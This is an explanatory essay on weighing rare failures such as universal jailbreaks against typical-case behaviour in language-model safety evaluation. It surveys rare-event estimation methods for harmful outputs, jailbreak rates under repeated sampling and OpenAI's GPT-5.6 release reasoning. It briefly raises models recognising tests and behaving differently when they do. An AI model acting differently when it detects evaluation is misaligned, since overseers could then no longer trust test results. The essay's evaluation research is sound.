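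Importance sampling did better in the tests, and both approaches beat random sampling. But the failures tested were single tokens in tiny models, while real failures are usually long answers or actions. The result shows that such estimates are possible in principle, but it doesn't give developers a tool for estimating the chance of a universal jailbreak.

### How the estimates hold up in newer tests

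Wu and Hilton's comparison made some of the methods look better than they are. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities, partly because their scoring formula couldn't handle an estimate of zero. A developer facing an unknown failure doesn't have those probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without this adjustment. Importance sampling often failed to find the rarest failures and returned zero, which is dangerous if a developer takes it literally. The recombination method avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest failures. The paper also introduced a new method, whose estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

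The best method depended on how errors were scored. When estimates that were too low and too high counted about equally, the new method usually did best. When low estimates were penalised much more heavily, the recombination method did best because it tended to err on the high side. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a developer is more worried about missing a disaster or raising a false alarm.

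In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled some and calculated how likely the original model was to produce the same text. Their results matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

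Their brute-force results also show that a single attempt can be misleading. When they took only each model's most likely answer to 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6%. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%, a gap of about ten percentage points that the single-answer test had missed.

The judge may have misjudged some of those answers, because even a very rare error becomes likely over 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues accept that judges like theirs can make mistakes.

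They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from below one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one question may therefore be almost useless for predicting the next. Estimates for many questions did predict the worst results on a separate set. However, that set was only about twice as large and contained rewordings from the same collection, so it was a much easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

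The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. The team used it to look for answers that were far too long or kept repeating themselves, which waste computing power. It keeps the prompts that produced the worst answers, tries similar prompts to find worse answers, and repeats the process. If a tester keeps the longest tenth of the answers three times, and 30% of the final group exceed the length limit, the estimated rate of such answers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

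This works because length is easy to measure and shows whether the search is getting closer. A refusal from a deployed chatbot shows much less about how close the attacker came. The prompts also come from an artificial mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", which seems fair. Developers can use these methods to compare models and decide where to test further, but a claim that the annual chance of a catastrophic jailbreak is 0.1% would need much better evidence.

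### The case for weighting typical cases

Users mostly encounter typical cases. If a developer tightens a filter to stop one more rare attack, the filter also blocks harmless requests that students, programmers and scientists make every day. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, but an evaluation that counts only successful attacks would still leave out the burden on these users.

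The objection to weighting typical cases is that users aren't the only people affected. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an attack may never have used the chatbot. Customers can complain to the developer about false positives, but the likely victims of a rare disaster don't know in advance that they will be harmed. This is a good reason to give them more weight than customer feedback would.

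Supporters of typical-case testing also point out that every system has a worst case. A rule that rejects any system with a universal jailbreak would have rejected every model the UK Institute had tested by December 2025. This is a strong argument against a simple pass-or-fail rule, but not against measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes.

Averages are also easier to compare and check. A developer can forecast a rate, release the model and see whether the forecast was right, which nobody can do for a catastrophe expected less than once a century. Ordinary conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, failure rates measured on artificial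 cases may be too high or too low. The traditional tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and tests for deceptive behaviour, so the comparison is weaker evidence about jailbreak testing, where a real attacker's prompts may look just as artificial.

### The case for weighting rare failures

Scale is a strong reason to give weight to rare failures. A system used billions of times will eventually fail in ways that no affordable test would reveal, and some harms are so severe that even one is unacceptable. Developers can learn from a thousand rude replies and improve the next version, but they can't wait for a system to help someone engineer a pathogen before they fix it.

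A second reason to weight rare failures is that attackers don't choose questions at random. A model might answer 99.999% of ordinary questions safely and still be unsafe if the remaining 0.001% contains a trick that anyone can copy. Improving its other answers doesn't stop that trick from working.

It is hard to decide how extreme a failure to include, because a tester can always imagine a worse one, and a large enough harm can outweigh everything else even at a tiny probability. In the earlier comparison, suppose System B's jailbreak could do ten billion units of harm instead of 100,000. The two systems would then be about equal if the chance of discovery were one in ten million a year. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the decision would depend on a guess.

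The problem is more manageable when the evaluation states who the attacker is and how much money and time they have. A developer can test whether a novice with a few thousand dollars, or an expert team with a month, can find a serious jailbreak. This leaves out some conceivable disasters, but other people can check the result. For accidental failures, a developer can similarly state the number of uses and the largest failure rate that the test could have missed.

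Averaging the two results into one safety score would be a mistake. A million polite conversations shouldn't offset a universal jailbreak that takes little effort, nor should a useful system look unacceptable because of a jailbreak that takes great effort and gives the attacker little added capability. The remedies also differ. A high rate of accidental failures calls for better training on ordinary requests, while an easy attack may call for account checks, monitoring or faster repairs.

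### What OpenAI weighed before releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports ordinary and difficult cases separately, and results sometimes improve on one while worsening on the other. The flagship version, Sol, produced acceptable answers to 94.8% of difficult prompts about sexual content, compared with 94.4% for GPT-5.5. But a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT use predicted that violations would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or about 200 more per million replies.

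Sol's score on difficult prompts about gore fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, but the simulation predicted about the same number of violations overall as for GPT-5.5, with significant changes only in sexual content and mental health. A developer who looked only at the difficult prompts would have worried about gore and missed the increase in sexual content. OpenAI judged that increase acceptable because the absolute rate remained low, so it was weighing a fairly mild harm by typical cases.

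For the most serious harms, OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize" those risks. The level depends on what a model could help someone do, so behaving safely in ordinary conversations wouldn't lower it.

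This is not a strict worst-case rule, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the UK Institute had found jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that other safeguards should stop an attacker who completes one of them. This reasoning is closer to an expected-harm standard, because it relies on the whole chain being unlikely to succeed. The US government was much less tolerant when it restricted Fable 5 over a single narrow jailbreak.

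The word "sufficiently" is the weak point in OpenAI's approach. Two reviewers could accept the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model, because one would tolerate a 1% annual chance of a serious attack and the other only 0.01%. A clearer rule would specify the attacker and budget that the safeguards must withstand, the harm they must prevent, and how much testing a developer must do before claiming that they meet this standard.
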